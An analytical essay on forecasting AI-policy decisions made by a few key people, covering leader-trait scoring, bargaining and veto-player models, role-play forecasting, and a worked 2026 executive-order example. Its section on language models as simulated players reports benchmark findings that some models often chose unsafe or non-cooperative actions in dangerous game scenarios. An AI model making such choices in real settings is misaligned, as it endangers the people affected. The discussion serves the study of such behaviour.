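| Belief in one's ability to control events | Verbs in which the speaker or the speaker's group plans or starts an action |
| Need for power | Verbs of forceful action, persuasion or control over others |
| Conceptual complexity | Words such as "possibly" and "for example", compared with words such as "absolutely" and "certainly" |
| Self-confidence | "I", "me" and "my" where the speaker starts something, has authority or receives approval |
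| Task focus | Words about plans and results, compared with words about people's feelings and loyalties |
| Distrust of others | Suspicious references to people outside the group |
| In-group bias | References to the speaker's own group as good, strong or in need of protection |

A speaker who uses 60 words like "possibly" and 40 like "absolutely" scores 60 percent on complexity. The score means little until the analyst compares it with other leaders' scores. Hermann prefers to analyze interviews and press conferences rather than speeches, because someone else usually writes the speeches.

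Stephen Dyson applied the method to Tony Blair's answers in the House of Commons. Blair scored high on need for power and belief in his ability to control events, and low on complexity. Dyson used these scores to help explain why Blair took Britain into the Iraq war. The scores fit the decision well, but Dyson already knew what Blair had decided, which makes it much easier to find traits that fit.

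People also choose their words for an audience, even in interviews. A lab head who says that AI "might" cause a catastrophe and "could possibly" do so within two years scores higher for complexity, though any honest description of an uncertain risk needs such words. The same person may sound quite different in a sales presentation. A cabinet secretary answering reporters may sound distrustful of a company because the president distrusts it. Scoring the text with software removes the coder's bias, but it doesn't correct for the speaker's reasons for talking that way.

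In a 1978 study of American foreign policy between 1898 and 1968, Lloyd Etheredge had judges rate how 36 presidents, secretaries of state and advisers treated other people, using biographies and insiders' accounts. He hypothesized that people carry their personal habits into world affairs, so a man who dominated his subordinates would be readier to use force abroad, and an outgoing one would be keener to cooperate with rivals. The ratings correctly predicted who took which side in more than three quarters of the disagreements he examined inside the government.

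Etheredge's design has an advantage over most studies of personality. The people he compared were arguing about the same crisis at the same time, so differences in the situation they faced can't explain why they disagreed. They did hold different offices, though, and a secretary of state has professional reasons to prefer talks. Biographers may also have introduced bias, since a writer who knows that a president sent in the Marines may remember more stories about him shouting at his staff.

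Research on chief executives has concentrated on narcissism, meaning an inflated view of oneself and a need for constant admiration. In 2007 Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick studied 111 chief executives of computer hardware and software companies. They measured narcissism by the size of the chief executive's photograph in the annual report, his or her prominence in press releases, use of "I" instead of "we" in interviews, and pay compared with the next-highest-paid executive. Companies whose leaders scored high made more and larger acquisitions and had more extreme results, both good and bad, but on average they performed about as well as other companies. Mukunda's unfiltered leaders also had extreme results in both directions.

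Each of these indicators has an ordinary explanation other than narcissism. A communications department may choose the photograph, and the board sets the pay. A board that wants bold acquisitions may hire a showy chief executive to make them, which is the problem that Fee and colleagues raised. The pronoun count is the weakest indicator. In 2015, Angela Carey and colleagues compared the speech and writing of more than 4,000 people with their scores on a narcissism questionnaire and found almost no relationship between narcissism and saying "I". None of these indicators amounts to a diagnosis, and the American Psychiatric Association forbids its members to give a professional opinion on public figures they have not examined.

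Lab heads have given many long interviews, and several have testified under oath, so analysts have plenty of material for scoring them with such methods. But there are very few lab heads, which makes it easy to find a trait that seems to explain what one of them did. Suppose one of five lab heads refuses a contract that the other four would sign, and an analyst scores all five on Hermann's seven traits. Even if a trait has nothing to do with contracts, the chance that the person who refused has the highest or lowest score on it is two in five. If the seven traits are independent, the chance that this happens on at least one of them is 97 percent.

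## How to build a few-player model and how well such models forecast

A few-player model doesn't need personality scores. Since the 1980s, the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has forecast policy decisions from three numbers per player: the outcome the player asks for, the influence the player could have, and how much attention the player gives the issue. Experts can usually estimate these more easily than they can measure a stranger's need for power. The simplest version takes a few minutes to calculate by hand, and several researchers have compared forecasts of this kind with what happened.

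### Turning a dispute into numbers

The analyst starts by describing the issue as a scale. For example, the strictness of government review before a model's release can run from 0 (no review) to 100 (a compulsory licence), whereas "What will Trump do about AI?" has no obvious scale. The points in between need descriptions too, because otherwise one expert may use 40 to mean a voluntary three-month review and another may use it to mean a compulsory two-week review.

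People could also disagree about which of those two reviews is stricter, because how long a review lasts and whether it is mandatory are separate questions. An analyst can model the two questions separately, but will then miss bargains in which a player accepts a longer review in return for keeping it voluntary. Bueno de Mesquita (2011) warns in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* that his models are less reliable when the same players deal with each other often enough to trade favors.

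The next step is to list the players, meaning everyone who will try to influence the decision, whether or not they hold office. People who want the same thing can share an entry, though this treats them as a single actor.

Each player then gets three numbers, usually between 0 and 100:

- Position is what the player is currently asking for, which may be more extreme than what the player would accept. This can be hard to pin down. In May 2026 Sacks reportedly told officials that he could live with a draft that he opposed a few days later.
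- Capability is how much the player could sway the outcome if everyone tried as hard as they could.
- Salience is how readily the player puts other business aside to deal with the issue.

A player's weight is their capability multiplied by their salience, so a powerful person who is busy with other issues may count for less than a minor official who works only on this one.

Two simple forecasts are the weighted mean and the weighted median of the players' positions. If player i has position xᵢ and weight wᵢ, the weighted mean is Σwᵢxᵢ / Σwᵢ. To find the weighted median, the analyst adds the players' weights in order of position, starting from the lowest, until the sum passes half of the total. The position of the last player added is the median. It is the natural forecast for a vote, because no other position can beat it if every player backs the nearer option. The mean is better suited to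 a negotiation in which everyone concedes something.

### The May 2026 order as an example

The table applies this method to the executive order on model review. The numbers are invented to show the arithmetic and are not estimates of what these people wanted.

| Player | Position | Capability | Salience | Weight (capability × salience ÷ 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks | 5 | 40 | 90 | 36 |
| Lab heads opposed to the order | 10 | 30 | 80 | 24 |
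| President | 20 | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Wiles | 50 | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| Bessent | 60 | 50 | 80 | 40 |
| Lab heads in favor | 60 | 30 | 70 | 21 |

The weights add up to 181, so the median is the position at which the running total passes 90.5. The first three players' weights add up to 90, and Wiles's brings the total to 120, so the median is Wiles's position, 50. The mean is 34.

If the president starts paying attention and his salience rises from 30 to 80, his weight becomes 80 and the total becomes 231. The running total then passes the halfway mark of 115.5 at his position, so the median drops to 20, while the mean falls only to 31. Under the median rule, the president's attention affects the forecast more than any persuasion among the advisers does.

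Removing Sacks from the list leaves the median at 50 if the president is distracted and at 20 if he is attentive. By this test, Sacks mattered only if he got the president to pay attention, which is roughly what the reports of his phone call describe.

But removing a player is a different test from changing the player's choice, and the first section defined being pivotal by the second test. If Sacks had stuck with the draft, at a position of 50, the median would have stayed at 50 even with an attentive president. The two tests can therefore give different answers about the same person from the same table, so an analyst should say which one was used.

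The median of 50 is also sensitive to small changes in the inputs. If the president's salience were 32 instead of 30, or Sacks's capability 42 instead of 40, the median would be 20. No expert can estimate anyone's attention to within two points. Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *Applications of Game Theory in Support of Intelligence Analysis*, recommends altering the inputs at random to see whether the forecast changes. Here the median would sometimes be 20 and sometimes 50, and the method gives no way to choose between them. The mean hardly moves under such small changes, but it falls between two camps, at a position nobody holds.

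### One signature

If we remove the president from the original table, the median is still 50, so the model forecasts the same executive order even though the order needs the president's signature. In a council that decides by vote, a player's weight can be their number of votes, but an executive order has no votes to use as weights.

The weights could instead describe persuasion. The president's weight in the original table is 17 percent of the total, so under the mean rule about a sixth of the decision comes from his own view and the rest from people who talk to him. That is believable for a president who has hardly thought about the subject. When he pays attention, his share rises to 35 percent, which still seems low for the only person who can sign. Weights could also describe how much trouble each person could cause after the decision, since a lab head who dislikes a voluntary review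 can refuse to take part. Experts who score capability need to know which meaning the analyst intends, because Sacks would score high on persuading the president but low on the ability to cause trouble by refusing to cooperate.

The political scientist George Tsebelis uses no weights. In his theory of veto players, policy changes only if everyone whose consent is required prefers the new policy to the existing one. The theory leaves out attention and any influence short of a veto.

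For the May order, the president is the only veto player. If the existing policy is 0 and he wants 20, he prefers anything between 0 and 40 to no order, so he should refuse an order at 50, the median forecast. Within that range, the result depends on who writes the draft. Wiles or Bessent would aim just below 40, while Sacks would offer 5. This model describes a gatekeeper's power better than a capability score does, but it fits the events of May less well. Officials expected Trump to sign a draft that he then rejected, so either they had misjudged the range he would accept or they were relying on him not to look closely.

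Tsebelis's theory is most useful for explaining why policy stays the same. Suppose a review system is in force at 30, and changing it requires a statute acceptable to both the president, who wants 20, and a group of senators, who want 60. The president would reject any stricter rule and the senators would reject any looser one, so the policy stays at 30. A third veto player who wanted 40 would make no difference, since that player would accept any change the other two accepted. Weighted averages, by contrast, nearly always forecast some movement. When change is possible, though, the veto approach gives only a vague forecast, such as the range from 0 to 40.

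### Bargaining in pairs

Bueno de Mesquita's own models go further than an average. In the older one, which he calls the expected utility model, every player considers every other player in turn and decides whether to challenge that player's position. The rival resists with a probability equal to the rival's salience s, and otherwise gives in. If the rival resists, the challenger wins with probability p, which depends on the power of both sides and their allies. Challenging is therefore worth

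s[p × U(win) + (1 − p) × U(lose)] + (1 − s) × U(win),

where U is the value of each result to the challenger. If winning is worth 1, losing 0, s is 0.8 and p is 0.6, a challenge is worth 0.68. The player makes it if leaving the rival alone is worth less than that.

The newer model adds a fourth input, resolve, which runs from 0 for someone who will not compromise to 100 for someone who would accept any deal. Players are also unsure whether a rival prefers coercion to compromise and whether the rival will fight back when pushed. They start with even odds on both and revise them as they bargain. Six players make 30 ordered pairs, so the computer plays 30 games each round. It stops when it projects that another round would leave the average player worse off. The forecast is a weighted mean of the proposals that players could take seriously.

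Bueno de Mesquita admits that some rules, including the one for stopping, are arbitrary. Another analyst could choose equally sensible rules and get a different forecast from the same inputs. That would be a minor drawback if the model's added complexity made the forecasts much better.

### The CIA's forecasts

The best-known evidence comes from Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst who evaluated the older model. Bueno de Mesquita cites Feder's work as the source for a success rate of about 90 percent in more than 1,700 cases. In an article on the Hoover Institution's site, Feder describes testing the model on "scores of issues" before the events happened. Forecasting an event is much harder than explaining a known result, but scores of issues are far fewer than 1,700.

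The forecasting researcher Kesten Green pointed out that the government analysts who supplied the inputs were also right about 90 percent of the time. Bueno de Mesquita replied that Green had left out the more important comparison. According to Feder, the model predicted the outcome precisely in about 60 percent of cases, twice as often as the analysts, and it was right when the two disagreed.

The 90 percent figure means little on its own. Bueno de Mesquita concedes that most of the published assessments don't explain how they measured accuracy. We also don't know how hard the questions were. If governments leave a policy unchanged in 85 of 100 cases, someone who always forecasts no change will be right 85 percent of the time. Outsiders can't easily check the figure, partly because the dates of some forecasts remained classified.

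The comparison with the analysts is harder to dismiss, because the model's forecasts and theirs covered the same questions and used the same information. It suggests that specialists know a lot about what each player wants but are not good at working out what happens when those wants conflict. If so, writing the numbers down is worth the effort. But the CIA's specialists followed their subjects for a living and had secret sources. An outsider who scores Bessent's salience from an Axios story has much worse information, and the calculation can't make up for that.

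### 162 European decisions

A more open test uses European Union decisions. Robert Thomson and colleagues compared several models on 162 issues in *The European Union Decides* (2006), with every position and outcome on a scale from 0 to 100. Bueno de Mesquita later ran his new model on the same data and on nine further issues for which experts had also estimated resolve. The table gives the errors in points when every player has equal capability.

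| Method | Average error, 162 issues | Median error, 162 issues | Average error, nine issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean of starting positions | 22.5 | 14.4 | 11.8 |
| Median of starting positions | 28.2 | 20.0 | 29.4 |
| Older bargaining model | 30.2 | 20.5 | 21.5 |
| Newer bargaining model | 22.8 | 12.7 | 8.9 |

The older model, with the 90 percent record, did worst on the full set. Christopher Achen, who took part in the original project, found that the weighted mean did at least as well as any of the more complex models in the book. A later study by Gerald Schneider and colleagues used a different bargaining model and reduced the average error to 19.5, a modest improvement.

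None of these errors is small. If outcomes were spread evenly along the scale, always guessing 50 would give an average error of 25 points. Real outcomes may cluster at the ends, which would make 50 a worse guess, but an average error of 22 points would still be most of the distance between the two camps in many disputes.

Bueno de Mesquita defends the model by arguing that the European Union is the wrong place to test a theory of coercion, because the same governments meet constantly, respect one another's interests and trade concessions. He picked out 37 issues with no earlier policy to fall back on, where he expected harder bargaining. On those, the new model's average error was 16.9 points, against 19.4 for the weighted mean. On 111 issues that were new rather than amendments, the errors were nearly equal, at 23.4 and 23.8. His objection is reasonable, and a White House dispute probably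 resembles the 37 issues more than routine EU business. Even on those issues, though, 2.5 points is a modest improvement for a model that uses 30 games per round.

The new model looks much better on the nine issues, though nine is a very small number and the model's inventor ran the test. When he set everyone's resolve to 50 instead of using the experts' estimates, the average error rose from 8.9 points to 22.2, far above the simple mean's error. Most of the improvement came from knowing who was willing to compromise. That makes sense for AI policy too. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the most useful thing to know in advance was whether Amodei would ever give up his two limits, and a model would have added little for an analyst who knew that.

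The European results also favor the mean over the median for an average case. On the 37 harder issues, however, half of the median's forecasts were within 5 points, closer than with any other method, although its average error was 19.8. The median is often nearly exact but sometimes far off, which is to be expected because it can jump from 50 to 20 when one player's attention changes slightly.

### Game theorists against students

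Few researchers have asked whether expertise in game theory helps people forecast real conflicts. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, gave game theorists and students descriptions of real disputes, most of them disguised, and asked them to forecast each outcome from a short list of possible decisions. Other students acted out the disputes. Each read one role and negotiated in character with the others until the group reached a decision, which counted as its forecast, or ran out of time.

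Over six conflicts, the game theorists were right 37 percent of the time, students using their own judgement 28 percent and the role-players 64 percent. The game theorists beat the students only because of one case, in which a drug company's directors had to decide what to do about a harmful product. The game theorists were right about that case 84 percent of the time. *Assessing Game Theory* (Armstrong 2002) excluded it because it involved no interaction between opposing parties. Without it, the game theorists were right 28 percent of the time, the level of chance, and the role-players 61 percent. Armstrong had been testing role-playing for years and supplied some of the data, but the reason for excluding the case is sound.

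Commentators suggested that other kinds of conflict might suit game theory better. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) therefore added three disputes of types that game theorists had tried to forecast. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for all eight conflicts.

| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-players |
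|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' protest over state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker's plan to sell in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel company's investment in new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee's grievance over pay | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria's dispute over the Euphrates, 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
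| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The role-players beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen by chance about once in 256 times. The role-players' most common answer was right in seven of the eight conflicts, and the game theorists' was right in three. Experience did not help the game theorists, since those with less than five years in the field did slightly better than the others.

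These results are better evidence about game theorists than about game theory, because Green found no sign that any of them had built a formal model. In the first study they spent about 40 minutes on each conflict, and student raters who read their explanations gave them an average of 2.2 out of 10 for applying game theory. Only 21 of the 558 people Green contacted supplied forecasts. The studies test the kind of opinion a journalist usually gets by calling a game theorist, and such opinions have a poor record. They don't test Bueno de Mesquita's method, in which experts provide inputs and a computer works out the consequences.

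Other specialists do no better without a method. Green, in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices and found that neither group did much better than guessing. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* describes an easy method that raised accuracy from 32 to 46 percent. Experts list similar past cases, rate how similar each is to the present one and note how it ended, and somebody else turns the list into a forecast.

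Role-playing probably works because a person thinking alone finds it hard to work out how several people will react to one another. The steel company's dispute most resembles the situation in the White House in May 2026. It had ten roles, and the students could talk privately before the chairman called a meeting. Ten of the 17 groups chose to buy two new plants, as the company actually did, whereas most of the game theorists expected it to buy none.

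An analyst could have tried the same thing with the executive order in an afternoon, at little cost. But Green's descriptions came from informed and neutral observers, often with help from people who had been present. A description of the White House written on 19 May would have listed Sacks as willing to accept the draft, and the students might well have signed it. The order also involved more than two sides, and *Assessing Game Theory Role Playing and Unaided Judgment* finds that the method predicts best when two parties in conflict respond to a large change.

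People may also ignore a good forecast that they dislike. Green describes how executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, acted out a coming change in their market. They disregarded the result because it was so far from what they thought rivals should do. A manager later admitted that it had turned out to be right, "to our cost".

### Tabletop exercises on AI

People who work on AI policy already role-play crises in tabletop exercises, where an umpire decides the results of the players' choices. In one such game, Intelligence Rising, teams represent governments and technology companies as they develop more powerful AI systems. Its organisers have written about lessons from 43 games over four years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran about 25 exercises while preparing *AI 2027*, its scenario of how superhuman AI could arrive.

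Green's figures don't apply to these games. His students worked on one decision that real people had already made, so he could score the results. The AI games cover years of invented history and can't be scored until those years have passed.

The umpire also has much more to decide. *Adjudication the diabolus in machina of wargaming* (2011), a paper on military games, argues that new kinds of conflict offer too few past examples to set the odds for a throw of the dice. Umpires have to rely on specialists' judgement instead. In a game about AI, they must rule on whether a secret training run succeeds and whether the resulting model obeys its makers. An umpire who thinks that cutting corners on safety leads to disaster will rule that it does, so when players lose control of their AI, the outcome reflects the umpire's beliefs. The players may share those beliefs if they come from the same small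 field.

These exercises are better for finding moves that nobody had considered. A group that acted out a dangerous model release in early 2026 might have noticed that no official could order a model off the market, and looked for another power to use. Someone playing the commerce secretary might have thought of an export licence. That option would have been worth knowing about in advance, even though nobody could have estimated its likelihood from the game.

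### Language models in place of people

Language models can now play all the parts in a game hundreds of times for less than it costs to run the game with students for one afternoon. The main question is whether the models behave like the people they represent.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put seven AI models in charge of companies in a simple AI race. In each round, a company chooses safe development, which moves it forward by 1, or unsafe development, which moves it forward by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a one-in-five chance of ending after each. The leader wins a prize of 100 but may lose everything. The risk of that grows with the leader's share of unsafe rounds and reaches a set maximum if every round was unsafe. If the maximum is 60 percent, a winner that was unsafe in a third of the rounds has a 20 percent chance of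 losing everything.

Before interpreting any choices, the researchers checked whether the models could follow the game. Some could recite the rules well but were poor at tracking the state of the race or calculating expected payoffs. Their choices also changed when the researchers supplied the correct arithmetic or changed the required answer format, although the rules stayed the same. Chief executives may also be bad at arithmetic, but if the answer format determines whether a simulated company takes a catastrophic risk, the simulation tells us little about chief executives.

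The choice of language model also matters. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 dangerous situations, each built on one of six standard games. Overall, the models failed to choose the action best for both sides combined in 39 percent of cases, but they differed widely. In prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus chose the cooperative action 98 percent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 percent. In assurance games, the kind that lab heads may face over slowing down, the share of cooperative choices ranged from 20 to 85 percent.

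Cobben and colleagues were testing how safely the models act, and did not ask them to imitate anyone. Detailed instructions to behave like a particular person might narrow the gaps. Still, when an analyst casts a language model as a lab head, the forecast may depend on which company made the model. Running the same model a thousand times doesn't help, because it only measures that model's habits more precisely. Newer models may follow instructions and play games much better than the ones in this study, which date from 2025 or earlier, but that doesn't mean they would choose what Altman or Bessent would choose.

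Language models can also supply the inputs. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a lab deciding when to release an AI model that both defenders and attackers of computer systems could use. The lab chooses a release date first, anticipating how defenders and attackers will then race to patch or exploit software flaws. A panel of language models estimated how much each new AI model would help at each stage. The study finds that the lab does best by giving defenders the model before everyone else, because a simultaneous release gives them no head start.

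Landolt and colleagues' model has only three players, but they are roles rather than people, and the attacker simply wants to do as much damage as possible. The model is more useful for advising a lab than for forecasting what a particular lab head will do. A panel of language models can reasonably estimate technical abilities because it can draw on many published tests. It is less suited to estimating how closely the president is following a draft order. The panel would have the same leaked accounts as everyone else, and if five models based their estimates on the same Axios story, those estimates would not be independent.

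A fairer trial of language models as stand-ins would repeat Green's experiment with them. The conflicts would have to have ended after the models were trained, since the training data might otherwise include the results, and students should act out the same cases for comparison. If the models matched the 62 percent accuracy of Green's students, they would be a very cheap way to forecast a dispute among a few people.

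## Why few-player models of AI policy are hard to test

Green could score his students' forecasts because the conflicts were over and informed observers had described them. An analyst of AI policy usually works from news reports about decisions that a few people made in private. A few-player model can therefore stay in use for years without anyone learning whether it is right. Most of these difficulties have partial remedies.

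### Anonymous sources and Susie Wiles's departure

Much of what outsiders know about the White House's AI decisions comes from unnamed people, many of whom took part in those decisions. The participants know the most, but they have a stake in who gets the credit or blame. The reports about Wiles's future as chief of staff show how hard such accounts are to use, even when readers eventually learn what happened.

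On 5 June 2026, the Daily Mail reported that Wiles was preparing to leave after the November midterm elections. Three days earlier, Trump had signed the order on model review that she had helped revive. The Yeshiva World's *I Am Not Going Anywhere* (2026) summarises the story, which cited five White House insiders. They said Wiles had fiercely opposed Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting director of national intelligence, and felt insulted when Trump went ahead. One said she was completely drained. Wiles was being treated for breast cancer, a diagnosis she had made public in March.

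Wiles wrote that evening that she was "not going anywhere" and called the story "Friday fiction". A White House account dismissed it as the work of a "wannabe reporter" with ignorant sources, according to Raw Story's *White House quickly tries to stomp out story of Susie Wiles' reported departure plans* (2026). But when the newspaper contacted Wiles before publication, she rejected the claims of tension with Trump without denying that she planned to leave.

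The rumours that Wiles would be fired returned in October. *Trump advisers reject talk of a Wiles firing* (Talcott, 2026) reported that nearly a dozen people close to Trump doubted them. One adviser blamed people who were trying to get her job. Trump said there was "zero chance" he would replace her. Wiles resigned less than three weeks later, two days after Republicans lost Congress.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
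|---|---|---|
| The June report | Some insiders expected her to leave after the midterms | Whether she had decided, and why |
| Her denial | She was not leaving then, and wanted people to know it | What she planned for November |
| The October denials | Trump had no plan to fire her, or his advisers wanted reporters to think so | Whether she would choose to go, and what Trump would do after a defeat |
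| Her replacement in November | The June sources were right about the timing | Whether they were right about the reasons |

The correct timing is weaker support for the June sources than it seems, because someone who knew nothing about Wiles could have made a respectable guess. Trump replaced his White House chief of staff three times in the four years of his first term. At that rate, the chance of a change in any five months is about 27 percent, and a bad election makes a change more likely.

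Wiles's reasons for leaving are harder to establish. *Trump replaces chief of staff Susie Wiles with Stephen Miller* (Pantazi, Caputo and Walker, 2026) cites sources who called the departure mutual and said that Trump blamed her for the election losses. One source who had spoken to Wiles said she could have stayed but saw no point. If that is right, she might still be chief of staff had Republicans held Congress, but if the June sources were right, she would have left anyway. Both accounts predict a departure in November, so we can't tell from the departure which is true.

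Reports even differ on who ended Wiles's tenure. AP's *Stephen Miller replaces Susie Wiles as Trump’s White House chief of staff* (2026) cites one unnamed person as saying that she gave Trump her resignation. Fiallo's *Trump Fires Susie Wiles and Promotes Reviled Aide in White House Purge* (2026) calls her departure a firing. Testing a few-player model requires knowing which it was, because the pivotal choice was Trump's if he forced her out, but hers if he would have let her stay.

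A claim is weaker evidence when its source has a stake in the story. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a certain adviser changed the president's mind. The adviser's friends would tell reporters that this happened 90 percent of the time if it were true and 60 percent if it were false. After hearing their claim, the analyst should raise the estimate only to 39 percent, and should not raise it further if another friend repeats the same story.

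The best remedy is to rely on dated documents and sworn testimony where they exist, and to give extra weight to statements that hurt the person making them. Emil Michael's email telling Amodei that they were "very close", which came out in court, revealed more about the Pentagon's negotiations than another anonymous interview would have. Without such records, an analyst can at least note what each source stands to gain, and count people who heard the same story from one person as a single source.

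### Dramatic cases and convenient motives

Reporters write about a president who cancels a ceremony three hours before it starts, but seldom about an agency that tests another model and files the result. Suppose officials make 100 decisions about AI, and one person's intervention changes the outcome of 10. If reporters cover 8 of those 10 and 8 of the other 90, an individual will have changed the outcome of half the decisions readers hear about, although the true share is one in ten. The best-known episodes of recent years, from Altman's dismissal to the export controls on Fable, all reached the public through this selective coverage.

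Analysts can reduce this bias by choosing cases by a rule before looking at who was involved. For example, they could study every frontier model that American labs released in 2026 and ask whether anyone was pivotal to the timing or terms of each release. Releases that no official tried to stop would count as much as Fable's. This method would still miss proposals that a gatekeeper shelved, which may be where gatekeepers have the most influence.

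Analysts also often infer motives from the acts they want to explain. An analyst who sees Trump cancel the order on model review may conclude that he dislikes regulation, and then cite that dislike as the reason he cancelled it. When Trump signs an order twelve days later, the analyst can add that he also fears a catastrophic cyberattack. Both statements may be true, but this method can't test them, because the analyst could have inferred a motive to fit whatever Trump did.

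Any single choice between two options fits some set of payoffs, but several choices together may fit none. A president who picks voluntary reviews over no reviews, and no reviews over compulsory licences, will also pick voluntary reviews over licences if his aims are stable. If he picks licences instead, either his aims have changed or the analyst has misunderstood them.

The remedy is to estimate a person's aims from earlier evidence, write them down and not revise them to fit later events. An analyst who had done this for David Sacks, using his public statements in 2025, would have expected him to oppose the May draft. Sacks instead told officials he could live with it, and the wrong prediction would have been useful information. Byman and Pollack describe a common objection among political scientists that individuals differ too much for general theories. If that were true of AI policy,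 aims learned from one dispute would be useless in the next, and a few-player model could describe the past but not predict anything.

People also tend to credit character for what circumstances caused. In 1967 the psychologists Edward Jones and Victor Harris had students read essays for and against Fidel Castro and judge what the writers thought. Even students who knew the writers had been assigned a side tended to assume the writers believed what they had written. Journalists and historians face a similar temptation. According to The Dish's *The Power Of Great Leaders* (2013), a collection of political scientists' comments, leaders often come to personify abstract trends and forces.

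In June 2026 Amodei argued with officials who wanted Fable taken down, while Altman agreed to let the government vet GPT-5.6's first customers. This contrast is weak evidence that Amodei is stubborn and Altman accommodating, because officials wanted Amodei to withdraw a product already on sale, while Altman only had to stagger a launch and had just seen what happened to Anthropic. A fairer test compares different people in nearly the same position, such as the two interim chief executives at OpenAI in November 2023, or one person in different positions, such as Newsom with his two bills.

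### Players who are missing, leave or read the forecast

A list of players drawn from White House reporting in June 2026 would have included Trump, Wiles, Bessent, Cairncross and Sacks. It would have left out the two appeals judges who later upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, the Chinese officials who decided how many of Nvidia's chips could enter their country, and the voters who may have been the reason Wiles lost her job. OpenAI's directors made a similar mistake in 2023 when they overlooked their own staff and investors.

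Suppose a model correctly predicts 80 percent of the decisions its players settle among themselves, but someone other than those players overturns the result in a quarter of all cases. The model will then be right only 60 percent of the time, however well the analyst understands the players.

An analyst can look for missing players by following a decision from first draft to practical effect and asking at each step who could stop it. For a chip export, the answer includes the customer's government as well as the official who signs the licence. The analyst can then add the missing players one at a time and keep those who change the forecast. A longer list requires more guesses about what people want, so it helps to set aside some probability for an outcome that nobody on the list chose.

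The list also goes out of date. If each of six players independently has a 10 percent chance of leaving within four months, the chance that all six stay is 53 percent. Trump's AI task force began its 120 days on about 4 October, and Wiles and Cairncross had both left before the halfway point. Players who stay can change their minds, as Sacks did within a week in May.

This is less of a problem for short-term forecasts and for conditional ones, such as "If Miller is still chief of staff on 1 February, the White House will publish the recommendations by 1 March." But if Miller leaves in January, the analyst cannot score the conditional forecast.

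Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome. If a widely read article names Bessent as the rising power in AI policy, lobbyists will take their proposals to him, which may make him more powerful. His rivals may also work harder to keep him out of meetings. The June report about Wiles might have led her to stay longer to prove it wrong, or led Trump to start thinking about successors, though there is no good evidence for either.

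An analyst can avoid influencing events by keeping the forecast secret until the decision, but must then prove that it wasn't written afterwards. One way is to publish a cryptographic hash before the decision. This is a short code that a computer calculates from the document containing the forecast. Readers can't work out the forecast from the code if the document also contains some random text to prevent guessing. When the analyst later releases the document, anyone can recalculate the code and check that the text hasn't changed.

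### How would we know that a leader mattered?

The political scientist Robert Jervis was somewhat sceptical of his field's new interest in leaders, and the title of his *Do Leaders Matter and How Would We Know?* (2013) raises the main difficulty. To know that a leader made a difference, we would have to compare what happened with what another leader would have done in the same situation, which we can't observe. Gautam Mukunda, quoted in Leading Blog's *Do Leaders Really Matter?* (2012), at least makes the comparison specific by defining a leader's impact as the difference between the actual outcome and the outcome under the most likely alternative leader.

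Statistical studies get around the problem by averaging over many leaders. For a single decision, the analyst has to reason about what would have happened if one thing had been different. Anyone who says that Sacks stopped the May order, for example, is claiming that Trump would have signed it without him. The historian E. H. Carr dismissed such counterfactual reasoning as a parlour game, but analysts can't make claims like this without it, though they can do it carefully.

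Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, proposed six standards that a careful counterfactual should meet. The table applies them to the claim that without Wiles, Trump would not have signed the order on model review on 2 June 2026.

| Standard | What it requires | The claim about Wiles |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Say exactly what changes and what follows from it | "Without Wiles" needs a date and a substitute |
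| Logical consistency | The change must not undermine the rest of the story | If she had left in April, there might have been no such draft to revive |
| Minimal rewrite | Alter as few known facts as possible | Two weeks of sick leave in late May is easy to imagine |
| Fit with theory | Use well-established generalisations to link cause and effect | Theories of gatekeepers support the claim, but theories that stress technology count against it |
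| Fit with statistics | Respect known frequencies | There is no good count of how often cancelled orders come back |
| Projectability | The same reasoning must make predictions that we can check elsewhere | Similar proposals should stall more often under Miller |

A claim about what would have happened without a particular person should specify why that person is absent, because the outcome can depend on the reason. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, asks what he would have eaten one morning if there had been no oatmeal in the kitchen. He would have eaten bread if his children had finished the oatmeal, but if nobody had gone shopping, there would probably have been no bread either.

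Many political counterfactuals fail because they are logically inconsistent. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, considers the claim that Richard Nixon, had he won the 1960 election, would have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. The claim relies on Nixon being more hawkish than Kennedy, but a more hawkish president might also have sent American forces to support the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. If they had overthrown Castro, there would have been no communist Cuba to put missiles in.

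The claim about Wiles has the same weakness if we imagine her absent too early. She helped reopen contact with Anthropic in the spring and rebuked Kevin Hassett for suggesting that the government might approve models the way it approves drugs. Without her, the May draft might have been stricter, or Sacks might have objected sooner. It is safer to remove her after the cancellation and claim that if Wiles had gone on leave on the evening of 21 May and a deputy had stood in for her, Trump would not have signed any order on model reviews by 2 June.

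Virmajoki thinks we can remove one thing and hold the rest of the world fixed. Lebow thinks such "surgical" counterfactuals are unrealistic because other things always change too. Virmajoki is right about Greenstein's first test, where the analyst works out what would have happened without Wiles's act and only has to remove the act. Lebow's objection holds for Greenstein's second test, where the analyst works out what another chief of staff would have done and so must say who that person is and how he or she got the job.

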